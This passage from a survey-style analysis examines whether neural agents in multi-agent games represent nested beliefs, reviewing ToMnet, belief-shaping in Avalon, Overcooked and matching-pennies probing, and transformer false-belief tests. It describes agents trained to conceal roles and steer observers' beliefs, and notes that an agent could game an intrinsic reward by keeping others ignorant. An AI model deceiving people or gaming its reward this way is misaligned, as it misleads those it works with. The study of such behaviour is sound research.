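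Looking inside the network does not end the dispute, though. In the game with the cup, a number in Ann's memory that rises when Bob watches her might stand for "Bob was facing me" or for "Bob thinks I know". We can distinguish the two by testing what else affects the number and what the number affects. If it also rises when Bob hears the cup move or when Carol tells him, and editing it changes both Ann's choice of coin and the size of her bet, then "Bob was facing me" does not adequately describe it.

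### Criteria for a nested belief

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that a network represents something: its activity carries information about the thing, the network uses that information, and it can misrepresent the thing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure. Nested beliefs still need a condition about error, because the other agent can be wrong, and a network that represents Bob's view of Ann has to track Bob's mistakes about her.

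| Criterion | A test in the game with the cup | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The belief is decodable beyond the agent's own history | the hidden state improves on a probe that has Ann's past moves, observations and next move | a plain record of events, or Ann's own decision |
| It departs from the truth when the other is mistaken | Ann lifts the cup in the dark and sees nothing, but Bob thinks she saw the coin | a record of what Ann knows |
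| Changing it changes behaviour | after an edit to "Bob thinks I don't know", Ann plays as if he had left the coin alone | leftover information |
| It transfers | Bob finds out in a way that never occurred in training | a rule for each familiar cue |
| The agent acts to alter it | Ann hides her peek when Bob would bet more if he thought she hadn't looked | prediction without any attempt to influence |

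The criterion about altering the belief needs the most care. Every move Ann makes in matching pennies changes Bob's estimate, whether or not she represents that estimate. Deception that looks deliberate can also be a habit. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* gives the example of a raven that pretends to hide food while others watch, and notes that an animal can deceive in this way just by learning how others respond. Ann's hiding is better evidence of a nested belief if she uses a method that training never rewarded, and if she stops hiding once Bob is convinced that she has looked.

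A network could meet all five criteria in some version of matching pennies with only a record of x, which is a first-order model. To show second-order theory of mind, it would have to meet them in a game like the one with the cup.

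## Can networks learn higher-order beliefs when the training asks for them?

A trainer can encourage a network to represent other agents' beliefs by supplying the right answers, rewarding it for predicting what others believe, or giving it partners that are each one step more sophisticated than the last. If networks could not learn nested beliefs even with this help, there would be little reason to expect them to do so from the task's reward alone.

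### Watching agents that are mistaken

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example of such training. Its network, ToMnet, is trained to predict what other agents will do from records of their behaviour. One part condenses an agent's past episodes into a vector that represents its character. Another condenses the current episode so far into a vector that represents its mental state. The last part uses both vectors to predict the agent's next move, the objects it will collect and the places it will visit. The training corrects only these predictions and does not specify which numbers should represent a goal or a belief.

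In the false-belief test, an agent moves through a grid maze that contains four coloured objects, one of which it prefers. It sees only the five-by-five squares around it and has to step on a star before it collects the object. One time in ten, the objects change places when it steps on the star. If this happens out of view, the agent goes back to where it last saw its preferred object, just as Murat goes back to the drawer.

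The ToMnet receives the whole maze as input, including changes the agent misses. For new agents, it correctly predicted that a change within two squares of the agent would usually stop it from turning back, and that a more distant change would matter much less. The difference was less sharp in its predictions than in the agents' behavior, because it predicted that changes beyond their view would have some effect.

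The result was much the same when the ToMnet's training included no such changes, so it had not memorised how agents respond to them. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained it on a mixture of agents with different fields of view, and it worked out from each agent's past behaviour how far that agent could see. A rule of behaviour with a fixed distance, such as "agents react to what is within two squares", would not explain this.

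Rabinowitz and colleagues had to add labels to get explicit statements about beliefs. They trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and used these reports to teach the ToMnet. Every agent was alone in its maze and had no beliefs about other agents, so the ToMnet could learn first-order theory of mind at most.

### Looking back at the other player's hand

Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put nested beliefs into the memory of an agent that also has to act. They number the orders as studies of children do:

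B⁰(Ann) = p(state of the world | Ann's history)

B¹(Ann) = p(Bob's B⁰ | Ann's history)

B²(Ann) = p(Bob's B¹ | Ann's history)

The agent has two GRUs. Reward trains one, and a separate belief loss trains the other, which represents the agent's beliefs as 128 numbers. The policy takes input from both.

For the zero-order belief, the trainer reveals the true state afterwards and adjusts the belief GRU so that a model reading its memory gives that state a higher probability. The first-order belief also requires Bob's history. The trainer runs Ann's own network on everything Bob saw and did to generate a sample of the states she would have considered possible in his place, then trains her belief GRU to predict that sample from her history alone. She needs this hindsight only in training, and Moreno and colleagues compare it to card players looking at everyone's hands after the game. The method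 assumes that Bob draws the same conclusions from his observations as Ann's network would. If he doesn't, she learns to predict what she would have believed in his place instead of what he believed.

The number of samples drawn from the other agent's belief is crucial. In one version of the tiger game, Ann stands at the doors and listens. Half the time the tiger growls, and she knows which door to avoid. Bob, further away, hears whether there was a growl but not where it came from, and has to predict whether Ann will open a door or go on listening. If his network learns from a single state sampled from Ann's belief in each episode, it can't distinguish certainty from indecision, because the sample is "left" half the time whether she is certain after a growl or undecided after silence. With ten samples, all ten match whenever she is certain. The chance that all of them are "left" is 50% after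 a growl but 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, after silence, so Bob can tell whether she knows. In the experiment, agents that learned from ten samples solved the game, while those that learned from one failed badly.

The larger experiment used Running with Scissors, in which two players collect rocks, papers and scissors on a grid while seeing only a small window around themselves. At the end, the game compares their collections by the usual rules, so a player does better by working out what the opponent is collecting and gathering whatever beats it. Agents with either zero-order or first-order beliefs clearly outscored a reward-only agent that had the same two GRUs. They also outscored an agent that learned to predict its opponent's moves and observations.

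The reward-only agent had the same memory, so the training signal presumably held it back, though it might have caught up with more training or different partners. A recurrent network can evidently represent a belief about a belief in a form its policy can use, if it is trained to do so with a signal other than reward.

When Moreno and colleagues trained three zero-order and three first-order agents together, the first-order agents earned more on average over eight runs. With one sample instead of ten, they did slightly worse than the zero-order agents. The comparison between one and ten samples is more informative because the single-sample agents had the same extra components and hindsight, and lacked only a usable record of how certain the opponent was.

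The beliefs in this game are about what players have collected. They seem to cover both players' collections, in which case a first-order Ann represents what Bob thinks she has collected. This models how he sees her in the weaker sense, because a collection of rocks is not a state of mind.

Second-order beliefs appeared only in a three-player version of the tiger game. Carol hears nothing, but she can see whether Bob is close enough to hear the growl. Bob predicts what Ann will do, or declines if he is unsure, and Carol predicts whether he will decline. Her network learned a belief about Bob's belief about Ann's belief, and with ten samples at each level it solved the game. But the game can be solved without such a belief. Bob always makes a prediction when he is close and always declines when he is far away, so a network with no model of anyone could learn the right answer from what Carol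 sees. Moreno and colleagues made her policy act on samples from the belief model, so her success shows that the samples contained the second-order information, but it doesn't show that reward would have produced it.

As in an interactive POMDP, each additional order multiplies the number of states needed to represent a belief. With ten samples per level and one other player, a second-order belief takes 1,000 states.

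### Rewarding agents for predicting beliefs

In the agents of Moreno and colleagues, predicting a belief correctly trains the memory but earns no points. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes to make it part of the reward. Each agent produces a vector of its own beliefs about the environment and a prediction of every other agent's vector. On top of the task reward it receives

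intrinsic reward = −(error in predicting the other agents' beliefs)

Suppose a door is locked but Bob believes it is open. Ann's loss is lowest if she predicts that Bob believes it is open, even though she knows it is locked. The paper calls Ann's belief about Bob's belief second-order, but it is first-order by the count used for children.

An ordinary training loss would improve Ann's predictions without changing her behaviour. Using the same error as a reward also affects where she goes and what she does, because she gains by reaching situations in which the others' beliefs are easy to predict, now and later. The paper proposes this reward to encourage agents to watch one another and communicate. However, Ann could also earn it by keeping Bob ignorant, since a belief that never changes is easy to predict.

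*ELIGN* (2022) comes closer to how others see the agent. It rewards an agent when its next observation is close to what its neighbours expected. That expectation is about the agent's next state, not its mind, so this is first-order too. The agent also has no access to its neighbours' expectations, so it approximates them by running its own predictive model on the part of a neighbour's observation that it can also see. In practice, the reward is therefore for doing what the agent's own model would predict from shared information. An agent could do that by behaving predictably, without its policy representing anyone's expectations.

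### Steering what observers conclude

In games with hidden roles, a player's success depends heavily on what others think of her. Avalon, for example, has two spies and three loyal players. A leader proposes a team for a mission, everyone votes on it, and any spy on the team can sabotage the mission. A spy does better if the loyal players trust her, and may also gain if the other spy recognises her.

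Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, train an agent to steer such beliefs. Opponent shaping usually means acting so as to change what another learning agent learns. Here the agent acts to change what observers believe about its role during the game. It keeps an estimate b(z) of the probability that an observer gives to each role z, and updates the estimate after each of its own actions a by Bayes' rule:

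b′(z) ∝ π(a | z) × b(z)

π(a | z) is the probability that a player with role z would have taken that action. One network plays all the roles, so the agent can get these probabilities by asking what it would have done itself in each role.

Suppose Bob thinks there is a 40% chance that Ann is a spy, and that a spy would reject the proposed team 60% of the time, while a loyal player would reject it 30% of the time. If Ann rejects it, his estimate rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. If she approves it, his estimate falls to 28%. These probabilities depend smoothly on the policy's weights. An algorithm can therefore calculate how a small change in the weights would alter Bob's belief several moves later. It can then adjust the weights toward producing beliefs that a second network, the critic, has learned to associate with winning.

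An earlier method, Bayesian Belief Manipulation, rewards the agent at every step for concealing its role. If Ann is a spy in this example, the method gives her 0.37 points for approving the team and takes away 0.36 for rejecting it, whatever the effect on the game. In Sane and colleagues' method, Ann learns from the task reward whether to hide her role or reveal it. They compared both methods with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in three games: Avalon; Rescue-the-General, where a red agent tries to kill a general before the blue team rescues him; and a game about collecting coins. The results below are means with standard errors, and k is the number of steps through which the algorithm follows the beliefs.

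| Method | Avalon, win rate | Rescue-the-General, win rate | Coin game, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| Bayesian Belief Manipulation | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| Belief shaping, k = 1 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| Belief shaping, k = 3 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| Belief shaping, k = 5 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
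| With estimated viewpoints, k = 1 | 0.557 ± 0.048 | not reported | not reported |
| With estimated viewpoints, k = 3 | 0.507 ± 0.012 | not reported | not reported |

Most of the gains are small compared with their standard errors. In Rescue-the-General, the best version beats PPO by 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.14 for the difference. With k = 5, the method does worse than PPO. Sane and colleagues predicted this kind of failure. If the agent's estimate of how an observer reads each action has a logarithmic error of up to ε, its estimate of the observer's belief can be off by as much as 2kε after k steps. With ε = 0.1, that is 0.2 after one step and 1 after five, on a scale where 2 means complete disagreement. The error in the learning signal can grow even faster, especially when observers are almost certain, because the calculation uses the logarithm of each probability, and a small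 error in a probability near zero causes a large error in its logarithm. There was little to gain in the coin game, where the hidden role changes every episode and a player can signal only by moving.

The clearest improvement came in Avalon with estimated viewpoints. To judge how Bob will read her vote, Ann needs to know what he thinks she could see, since a vote means something different if the voter knows who the spies are. The basic version of the agent uses its own observation as a stand-in for this. The better version uses a separate module to make an estimate for each observer. Sane and colleagues describe this as an estimate of what the observer believes the agent can see, but they train the module to reproduce what the observer himself sees. The module therefore seems to have learned a first-order model of the observer's information, which was enough to raise the win rate from 0.36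 to 0.56 with k = 1.

Being a spy determines what a player wants, so Bob's belief that Ann is a spy is arguably a belief about her goals. That would make her estimate of his belief second-order in the strict sense. Sane and colleagues wrote the list of roles, the belief and its update into the algorithm, so the network did not have to discover this structure. The networks learned how to act and what each set of beliefs was worth. Because the program stores the belief openly, nobody needs a probe to find it. But the stored numbers are the agent's model of the observers, which are ordinary trained policies and may not hold any such beliefs. All the agents trained together, so it is unclear whether the shaping would work on agents they had not trained with.

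### A ladder of training partners

A trainer can also build the nesting into the choice of partners, without changing the network or its reward. Each policy trains with a partner one level below it, as in level-k reasoning.

In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) used this method to train agents to play with partners they had never met. Agents that train only with copies of themselves tend to develop arbitrary conventions. In Hanabi, where players can give hints about the colours or numbers of each other's cards, "red" might come to mean "discard your oldest card", which a new partner would not understand. An earlier approach, Other-Play, prevents some of these conventions but requires the trainer to know the game's symmetries, such as that the colours are interchangeable. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and got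 competitive results without this knowledge, including when the agents played with a bot that imitates humans. Training an extra policy as a best response improved the results.

Levels could replace arbitrary conventions. For example, if level 0 plays at random, its hints carry no information beyond their literal content, so a level-1 policy learns to play a card only when the hints it has received show that the card is safe. A level-2 policy then learns to give the hints that a level-1 partner needs. A level-3 policy, whose partner gives useful hints, learns that a card is probably worth playing if the partner has just pointed it out.

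The trainer's schedule contains three levels of reasoning, but each policy only has to learn how one partner behaves. The level-3 player may have learned only that playing a card after a hint about it tends to earn points, even if an observer might describe it as thinking, "She knows what I need to know, so she must want me to play this card." Similarly, in the money request game, a level-3 network that trains against opponents who always ask for 18 learns to ask for 17, and doesn't need to know why they ask for 18.

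Of the methods discussed so far, this one comes closest to learning from reward alone, because no policy receives any information about beliefs. It also gives the least reason to think that a network represents beliefs. To make the nesting matter inside a single network, the trainer would have to mix partners of different levels and require the network to identify which one it was facing. Even then, the network might need only a label for each type of partner.

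### Training on first-order questions only

A network that has learned first-order theory of mind might extend it to the second order without further training. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, claim to have found this. They trained a transformer with about 370 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can look back at every word of a story, so it doesn't have to carry the story in a memory vector. They started it from random weights and trained it only on short stories, each with a question about what one character thinks.

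The stories are versions of the Sally–Anne test with four to six characters, one object and three or four containers. A shortened story with three characters might go like this: Ann and Bob enter the room. Ann moves the ball to the box and leaves. Carol enters. Bob moves the ball to the drawer and leaves. Carol moves the ball to the basket and leaves, and nobody comes back.

Wang and Wang built 12 sets of stories with different numbers of characters, containers and interactions, where an interaction means that one character was in the room when another left. They trained a network on more than a million stories from each set, and its accuracy on first-order questions reached nearly 100%. They then asked second-order questions ("Where does Bob think Ann thinks the ball is?") and third-order ones, which the network had never seen.

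Wang and Wang define chance as picking a container at random, which is right 33.3% of the time with three containers and 25% with four. Second-order accuracy was 1.68 to 2.36 times chance with three containers and 2.22 to 3.08 times with four. Third-order accuracy was 1.37 to 2.08 times chance with three containers and 1.52 to 2.69 times with four. With three containers, accuracy fell by 15 to 42 percentage points from the first order to the second, but by only another 2 to 12 points from the second to the third. Wang and Wang see a parallel with human development, in which the second order is the major step and further orders mainly add difficulty.

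But the stories make the first-order questions easier than they look. In the template, every character moves the object just before leaving, so the answer to "Where does Ann think the ball is?" is always the container in the sentence about Ann's move. A network could answer every first-order question correctly by finding the character's name and copying the container from that sentence, without representing what anyone believes.

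This trick also works fairly well on the harder questions. According to the answer key, if Bob was in the room when Ann left, he thinks that she thinks the ball is where she put it. If he wasn't, he assumes that she agrees with him. So the right answer is always the container of one of the two characters in the question. A network that picked one of the two names at random and copied that character's container would pick the right name half the time. It would also be right in a third of the other cases, because two characters often use the same container. Its accuracy would be 66.7%, twice what Wang and Wang call chance.

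Other simple rules do better. The table applies three of them to the smallest stories, with four characters, four interactions and three containers.

| Rule | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any container | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Copy from a random character in the question | 100% | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Copy from the first character in the question | 100% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
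| Copy from whichever of them left the room first | 100% | 88.9% | 77.2% |
| The trained network | nearly 100% | 78.7% | 69.3% |

The network scored within three points of what copying from the first character named in the question would score. It did worse on larger stories. With six characters, nine interactions and three containers, its second-order accuracy was 55.8%, lower than picking one of the two names at random would have achieved.

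The shape of the decline can also be explained without appealing to human development. Copying from a random character in the question loses 33 points from the first order to the second and 11 from the second to the third. The network lost 31 and 7 points on average over the six sets with three containers. Wilson and colleagues found the same kind of problem in tests of adults.

The accuracy of larger networks is harder to attribute to a simple rule. At about a billion parameters, second- and third-order accuracy both levelled off above 80%, which in the smallest stories is more than either rule based on the question's names would achieve. Copying from whoever left first would reach 80% for the second order and just under that for the third. A network might learn this rule if, given two names, it tended to use the one whose move comes earlier in the story. But the main network did not follow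 it consistently. In stories with six characters and three containers, the rule's accuracy would rise from 82% to 87% as interactions increased from seven to nine, while the network's accuracy fell from 66% to 56%.

Separating the questions by case would distinguish the rules. Bob saw Ann leave, so the answer to what Bob thinks Ann thinks is Ann's container, and copying from the first character in the question gives the wrong answer. Carol arrived after Ann had gone, so the answer to what Carol thinks Ann thinks is Carol's own container, and copying from whoever left first is wrong. Only a network that tracked who was in the room together would get both right. To show that the network represents a belief and not just a list of who was present, Wang and Wang would also need stories in which people learn about each other's beliefs in some other way, such as by looking through a window.

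## Do recurrent agents trained only on reward come to model their partners?

Without labels, belief losses or a planned sequence of partners, training encourages a recurrent network to learn about other agents only if doing so increases its reward. Several experiments show that such networks do learn information about the agents they meet, and one shows that the network relies on it. They learn how fast a partner works or which strategy an opponent follows, and in one case what another agent can see.

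### Cooks of different speeds

Mon-Williams and colleagues used Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a small kitchen and earn points for the soups they serve. They divided the work into two subtasks: putting ingredients into a pot, and serving, which means fetching a bowl, filling it and delivering the soup. Their learner, a GRU, received a reward for every delivery. For the first five million steps of training, it also received a shrinking reward for putting onions in the pot and for cooking a complete soup. No part of the reward concerned the partner. By contrast, *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a separate network on the same game to recognise a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, and the game supplies the correct answers.

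Each partner had one fixed network for each of the two subtasks, and its waiting time between actions could differ by subtask. In training, the researchers drew the two waiting times independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps, which gives 36 kinds of partner. In testing, they drew them from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 steps, of which 2 and 3 were also used in training and 0 and 10 lie outside the training range.

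A partner with waiting times of 1 and 9 is quick with ingredients and slow at serving, so the learner does best by keeping it on ingredients and serving the soup itself. An extra action let the learner set the partner's subtask, and the partner always obeyed. The learner was not told the waiting times and had to work them out from what happened in the kitchen.

The learner's own waiting time, which the researchers fixed at 2, also mattered. A faster learner settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work alone and so had no reason to model its partners. A slower one struggled to learn the game at all.

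Mon-Williams and colleagues compared the full agent with a feed-forward network, which has no memory, and with a GRU that had trained with only one partner. Across five kitchens, the full agent produced more soup than either. It also divided the work better, in that the greater a partner's advantage at one subtask, the more time the agent had that partner spend on it. For each kitchen and type of agent, the researchers trained the agent five times and kept the run with the highest reward, so the results show what such a network can learn, which may be more than it usually learns.

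### What the memory held

The researchers then recorded the agents' hidden states with 46 partners in all five kitchens, running 20 episodes for each combination. They trained linear probes to predict a partner's speed at one subtask from the agent's hidden state, averaged up to a given moment. They also probed a third kind of GRU, which had trained with the full range of partners but could not set the partners' subtasks. In its episodes, the partner changed subtask halfway through, so the agent could see it do both subtasks.

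At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose for all three recurrent agents. It was highest for the full agent, lower for the agent trained with only one partner, and lowest for the agent without influence, whose hidden states held the least information about its partners.

An agent that always has the same partner in training gains nothing by telling partners apart, but its hidden states still carry some information about a partner's speed. This is because a quick partner changes the scene more often than a slow one, and a recurrent network's memory depends on what it observes. The single-partner agent is therefore a better baseline for learned partner modelling than chance. The full agent beat this baseline, while the agent without influence fell below it despite having met every kind of partner. A varied population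 is evidently not enough if the agent cannot use the differences between partners, and the agent may even have learned to discard those differences.

Part of the full agent's advantage may come from storing its own decisions. Once it has found that a partner is better at serving, it can leave the partner on that subtask and stop storing how fast the partner is at either one. A probe could then infer something about the partner's speeds from the agent's memory of the subtask it chose. The agent without influence makes no such choice, so it has none to store. The full agent must still have identified which subtask suits the partner, but that takes less information than the two speeds. Conditional probing, with the agent's subtask choices as the baseline, would show how much information its memory holds about the partner's speeds beyond what those choices reveal.

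Mon-Williams and colleagues did not test how altering the hidden states would change behaviour. They suggest a related future experiment, in which an agent begins an episode with the hidden state from an earlier episode with the same partner. If the hidden state contains a usable model of the partner, the agent should allocate the work well from the start. An agent given the hidden state from an episode with the opposite kind of partner should begin with the wrong allocation.

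### A change of partner

In another experiment, the partner could change mid-episode. During training, it changed in half of the episodes, at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. The tests used three of the kitchens. Halfway through each 600-step episode, a partner that was fast with ingredients and slow at serving was replaced by one with the opposite strengths. Soup production dropped and then recovered. The agent kept its partner mostly on ingredients before the change and mostly on serving afterwards. Its average hidden states also moved towards those from episodes with the second kind of partner throughout.

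This shows in-context adaptation, because the network's weights stayed fixed. But the agent may not have needed to represent the new partner's abilities. It could have followed a simple rule of keeping the partner on its current subtask while soups keep coming and changing the subtask if they slow down. Following this rule requires only remembering recent deliveries and the current subtask. It would produce the same recovery, and the hidden states would move because the subtask had changed.

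Testing the agent with a partner that became equally slower at both subtasks would distinguish the two explanations. Production would fall, so an agent with the simple rule would change the partner's subtask. An agent that represented both abilities would not, since the partner would still be better at the same subtask.

### Cooking blind

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that could not see their partners. These agents observed only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. The partners worked only on ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. The test partners acted at random either 0–10% or 90–100% of the time, so each was either very competent or almost useless.

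The blind GRU averaged 9.43 soups per episode across five kitchens, with six new partners in each. A GRU trained with a single partner averaged 5.8, and a network without memory averaged 1.08. The blind agent could have learned about its partner indirectly, for example by going to the pot with a bowl and finding no soup ready. With these test partners, remembering whether the partner was any help would have been enough.

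The blind agent had no subtask to assign, yet it still adapted to its partners, so partner modelling does not seem to require control over the partner's work. It probably develops when the agent's best action depends on the partner. For example, a blind agent with a useless partner has to fetch the onions itself. In the earlier experiment, the agent without influence could see which subtask its partner was doing and take the other one, and the partner's exact speed may have made little difference to that choice.

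### Partners without an opinion of the agent

None of these experiments could have shown that a network models how its partner sees it, because the partners formed no view of it. They chose their actions with fixed feed-forward networks, which cannot remember anything about the learner from one step to the next. A slow learner and a fast one standing in the same place would look the same to such a partner. The learner also never had to persuade its partner to change subtask.

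The speeds are facts about behaviour. An agent that represents them attributes no belief or goal to its partner, so this is zero-order reasoning by the way orders are counted for children. If Bob chose his subtask according to how quick he thought Ann was, she would have a reason to track his opinion of her, but she would need only a first-order model to do so.

### Opponents that study the agent

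In an earlier study, *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, Ostrow, Yang and Seo trained an LSTM with 128 cells to play matching pennies against several opponents, some of which did keep track of its past behavior. In each round, the network received only its own last choice and whether that choice had won, which together reveal the opponent's last choice. The opponent changed every 150 rounds, and the network's input did not identify the current one.

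The researchers wrote 503 opponents in eight classes. They trained the network on the 310 opponents in three of the classes and kept the other 193 for testing.

| Opponent | How it chooses | Best possible share of wins for the network | In training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear combination | weighs recent choices and outcomes, with some randomness | above 50% | yes |
| Pattern | repeats a sequence of up to six coins | 100% | yes |
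| Exploiter of choices | looks for biases in the network's recent choices | 50% | yes |
| Exploiter of choices and outcomes | also looks at how the choices relate to earlier outcomes | 50% | no |
| Bandit | favours one coin with a fixed probability, which changes every 50–75 rounds | that probability | no |
| Softmax Q-learner | learns which coin wins more and usually picks it | above 50% | no |
| ε-greedy Q-learner | picks the coin with the better record, except for a share ε of random choices | 1 − ε | no |
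| Mimic | copies the network's choice from one to five rounds earlier | 100% | no |

The network adjusted to a new opponent within about 20 rounds. By then, a linear classifier could identify the opponent's class from the network's memory with 95% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three training classes. Accuracy reached 100% after 50 rounds. The same classifier still worked after the network had played 450 rounds against other opponents, so the network's representation of each class was stable. An earlier conference abstract by Ostrow reports that the network's adaptive play and a decodable representation of the opponent emerged together during training.

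Ostrow and colleagues then tested whether the network used this representation. If s is the memory vector and W contains the directions that the classifier uses to tell opponents apart, Ws gives the network's current position along these directions. The researchers moved it to a position c that belonged to a different class:

s′ = s + Wᵀ(c − Ws)

The edit changed the network's memory only along these directions. They were at right angles to the direction that determines the next coin, so the edit could not directly push the network towards heads or tails. The network's share of wins still fell to chance. The Overcooked study offers no comparable evidence that its agents depend on the information in their memory.

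It is less clear what the edit made the network do. If the network now treated a pattern opponent as an exploiter, it would play at random, which is the best reply to an exploiter, and win half of its rounds. But it would also win half if its memory had become useless. An edit that made the network choose a predictable wrong coin, and so win less than half of its rounds, would be more informative.

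### A library of opponents

The network also did well against the classes it had not met in training, earning rewards that did not differ significantly from those of networks trained on one class alone. To find out how, the researchers compared its average memory state for each new opponent with its states for the training opponents. For 129 of the 193 new opponents, the state was very close to one for a known opponent, which suggests that the network reused a strategy it had already learned. The researchers classed another 42 as extrapolation, because the states were far from those for every training opponent and also from those for the linear-combination opponent that best fitted the new opponent's behaviour. The remaining 22 were interpolation, where the network treats the opponent as a new member of a known class.

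Most of the network's success with new opponents thus seems to come from recognising familiar types of behaviour. Even when it had to extrapolate, its states mostly varied along the same few directions as in other cases, although they lay near the edge of the familiar range. Ostrow and colleagues are tentative about whether the network was combining old strategies in a new way.

None of this requires the network to represent an opponent's model of it. The exploiters come closest to modeling the network, since they estimate its habits and act on them. But the network can do no better against them than play at random, which it can do without knowing their estimates, so the game doesn't reward it for representing them.

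The Q-learners are more promising. Suppose Bob is a Q-learner who wins when the coins match. He keeps a value for heads and a value for tails, and each rises when he wins with that side and falls when he loses with it. He can win with heads only when Ann shows heads, so his values reflect how she has been playing. Suppose a losing streak has brought both values down to 0.05, and he then wins once with tails. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value of tails jumps to 0.335. If he makes no random choices and Ann now keeps showing heads, he will show tails and lose six more times before heads has the higher value. If Ann tracked his values, she would know when to switch to tails.

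A much simpler rule does nearly as well. If Ann keeps showing the same coin until it loses and then switches, she wins about six rounds in seven against this Bob. The researchers did not test whether the network's memory contained the Q-learners' values, so its good results against Q-learners could come from a rule of this kind.

### When a model of the opponent doesn't help

Petran and Edelkamp (2026) found a related limit when they gave an agent a built-in opponent model. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, two agents competed for food on a grid that each could only partly see. A transformer, trained on records of where the opponent had ended up, predicted where it was heading, and the learner received the prediction as a map. The map helped against opponents that were looking for food, including a new kind, but the advantage disappeared against an opponent that pursued the learner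 itself. The learner gains little from the map in that case because the opponent is heading wherever the learner is.

Their method also shows why learning such a model from reward can be difficult. When the two networks started training together, the early predictions were no better than noise, so the learner learned to give them almost no weight. It rarely started using them again, even after they improved. Petran and Edelkamp solved this by training the opponent model in advance.

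A network that learns only from reward may face the same difficulty, since representing its partner does not increase reward until the policy uses the representation, and using it does not help until it is fairly accurate. Ostrow found that adaptive play and opponent representation grew in parallel, which suggests that a network can overcome this difficulty by improving both a little at a time.

Petran and Edelkamp also blanked out the map after training. In some settings, the learner kept much of its advantage, so the predictions had helped mainly by making training more stable. An agent with a model of its opponent may therefore score higher without using that model while it plays.

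### Where others are going and what they can see

Two earlier projects looked for information in agents' networks about what other agents intend or perceive. One is the study by Matiisen and colleagues of agents that move to landmarks, in which a probe could partly predict where another agent would end up. The extended version adds that the probe did better than chance even at the first step of an episode, possibly because agents tend to go to the nearest landmark. The probe did worse on the network's second layer than on its first, perhaps because the second is closer to the choice of action.

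Accuracy never reached 100%, even at the end of an episode. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that an agent only needs to know whether its own landmark will be free, not which of the other agents will take which of the two remaining landmarks. A network trained on reward thus seems to have represented the distinction that affected its choice more clearly than the rest.

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) adapts the experiment in which a subordinate chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food. The learner, which has an LSTM layer with 128 cells, plays the subordinate. It receives 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant agent cannot see and loses 1,000 if the dominant agent can see the food. The dominant agent and the food start at random places, and the learner has to work out from their positions and the dominant agent's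 orientation whether the food is in view.

The best version of the learner took the food in 93% of episodes when it was safe to do so and avoided it in 99% of episodes when it was not. In three of the four versions, a linear probe could decode from the network whether the dominant agent saw the food. This information became easier to decode in later layers, up to around the LSTM, and slightly harder near the output.

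The four versions differed in whether the learner saw the grid from its own viewpoint or as a fixed map, and in whether it moved relative to its own body or by compass direction. When the researchers trained a network directly to answer whether the dominant agent could see the food, accuracy passed 90% within four rounds of training with the map, but was about 83% after 20 rounds with the learner's own viewpoint. But when they trained the learner on reward, only the version with its own viewpoint and body-relative movements performed well. The worst version took the safe food in 33% of cases.

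Labash and colleagues think this is because the learner also had to turn its answer into movement. This is simple if it sees food ahead and can move forward, but with a map it first has to work out which way it is facing. A network may therefore fail to earn reward from information about another agent even if that information is easy to extract.

Seeing is closer to a mental state than speed is, but the learner can solve this task without attributing any mental state to the dominant agent. That agent never moves or reacts, and the program applies the penalty, so the learner could treat the area in front of the agent as a danger zone. Labash and colleagues call the learner's ability only "level 0" perspective taking, because the network had 20 million steps of practice on this one task, while children and chimpanzees pass such tests without special training.

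### A game about who knows what

Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022), in *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, designed a game called SymmToM in which rewards depend on what others know. Three or four agents move around a grid, and each starts with some pieces of information. Each turn, an agent can move one square and say one piece it knows, which only agents in neighbouring squares hear. It earns reward for each new piece it hears and for each listener who didn't already know the piece it said. An agent that has collected every piece can visit its own base, where it receives a large bonus and forgets everything it has learned from the others, so there is always more to collect.

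Everyone can see the whole grid, so Ann may notice that Bob and Carol have met even though she didn't hear what they told each other. She then has to estimate what each of them now knows.

SymmToM also gives Ann a possible reason to use second-order theory of mind. Bob earns nothing by telling her something she already knows, so if he plays well, he chooses what to say based on what he thinks she knows. Suppose Carol has told Ann a piece of information while Bob was out of earshot. He may still think Ann lacks it and waste a turn telling her. If Ann can predict this, she can look for new information elsewhere. In this respect, the game is a better place to look for nested beliefs than Overcooked, where the partners have no nested beliefs.

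Sclar and colleagues compared several kinds of agent, all trained with others of the same kind. The simplest had no memory of earlier turns, and another used an LSTM. Three more carried a table of who knows what, with a program to update it after each turn. These tailored agents differed in how they guessed at conversations they couldn't hear. One assumed nothing had been said, one assumed each speaker chose the piece of information that the fewest listeners knew, and one used a small trained network. The input to a final "oracle" agent included what every agent actually knew.

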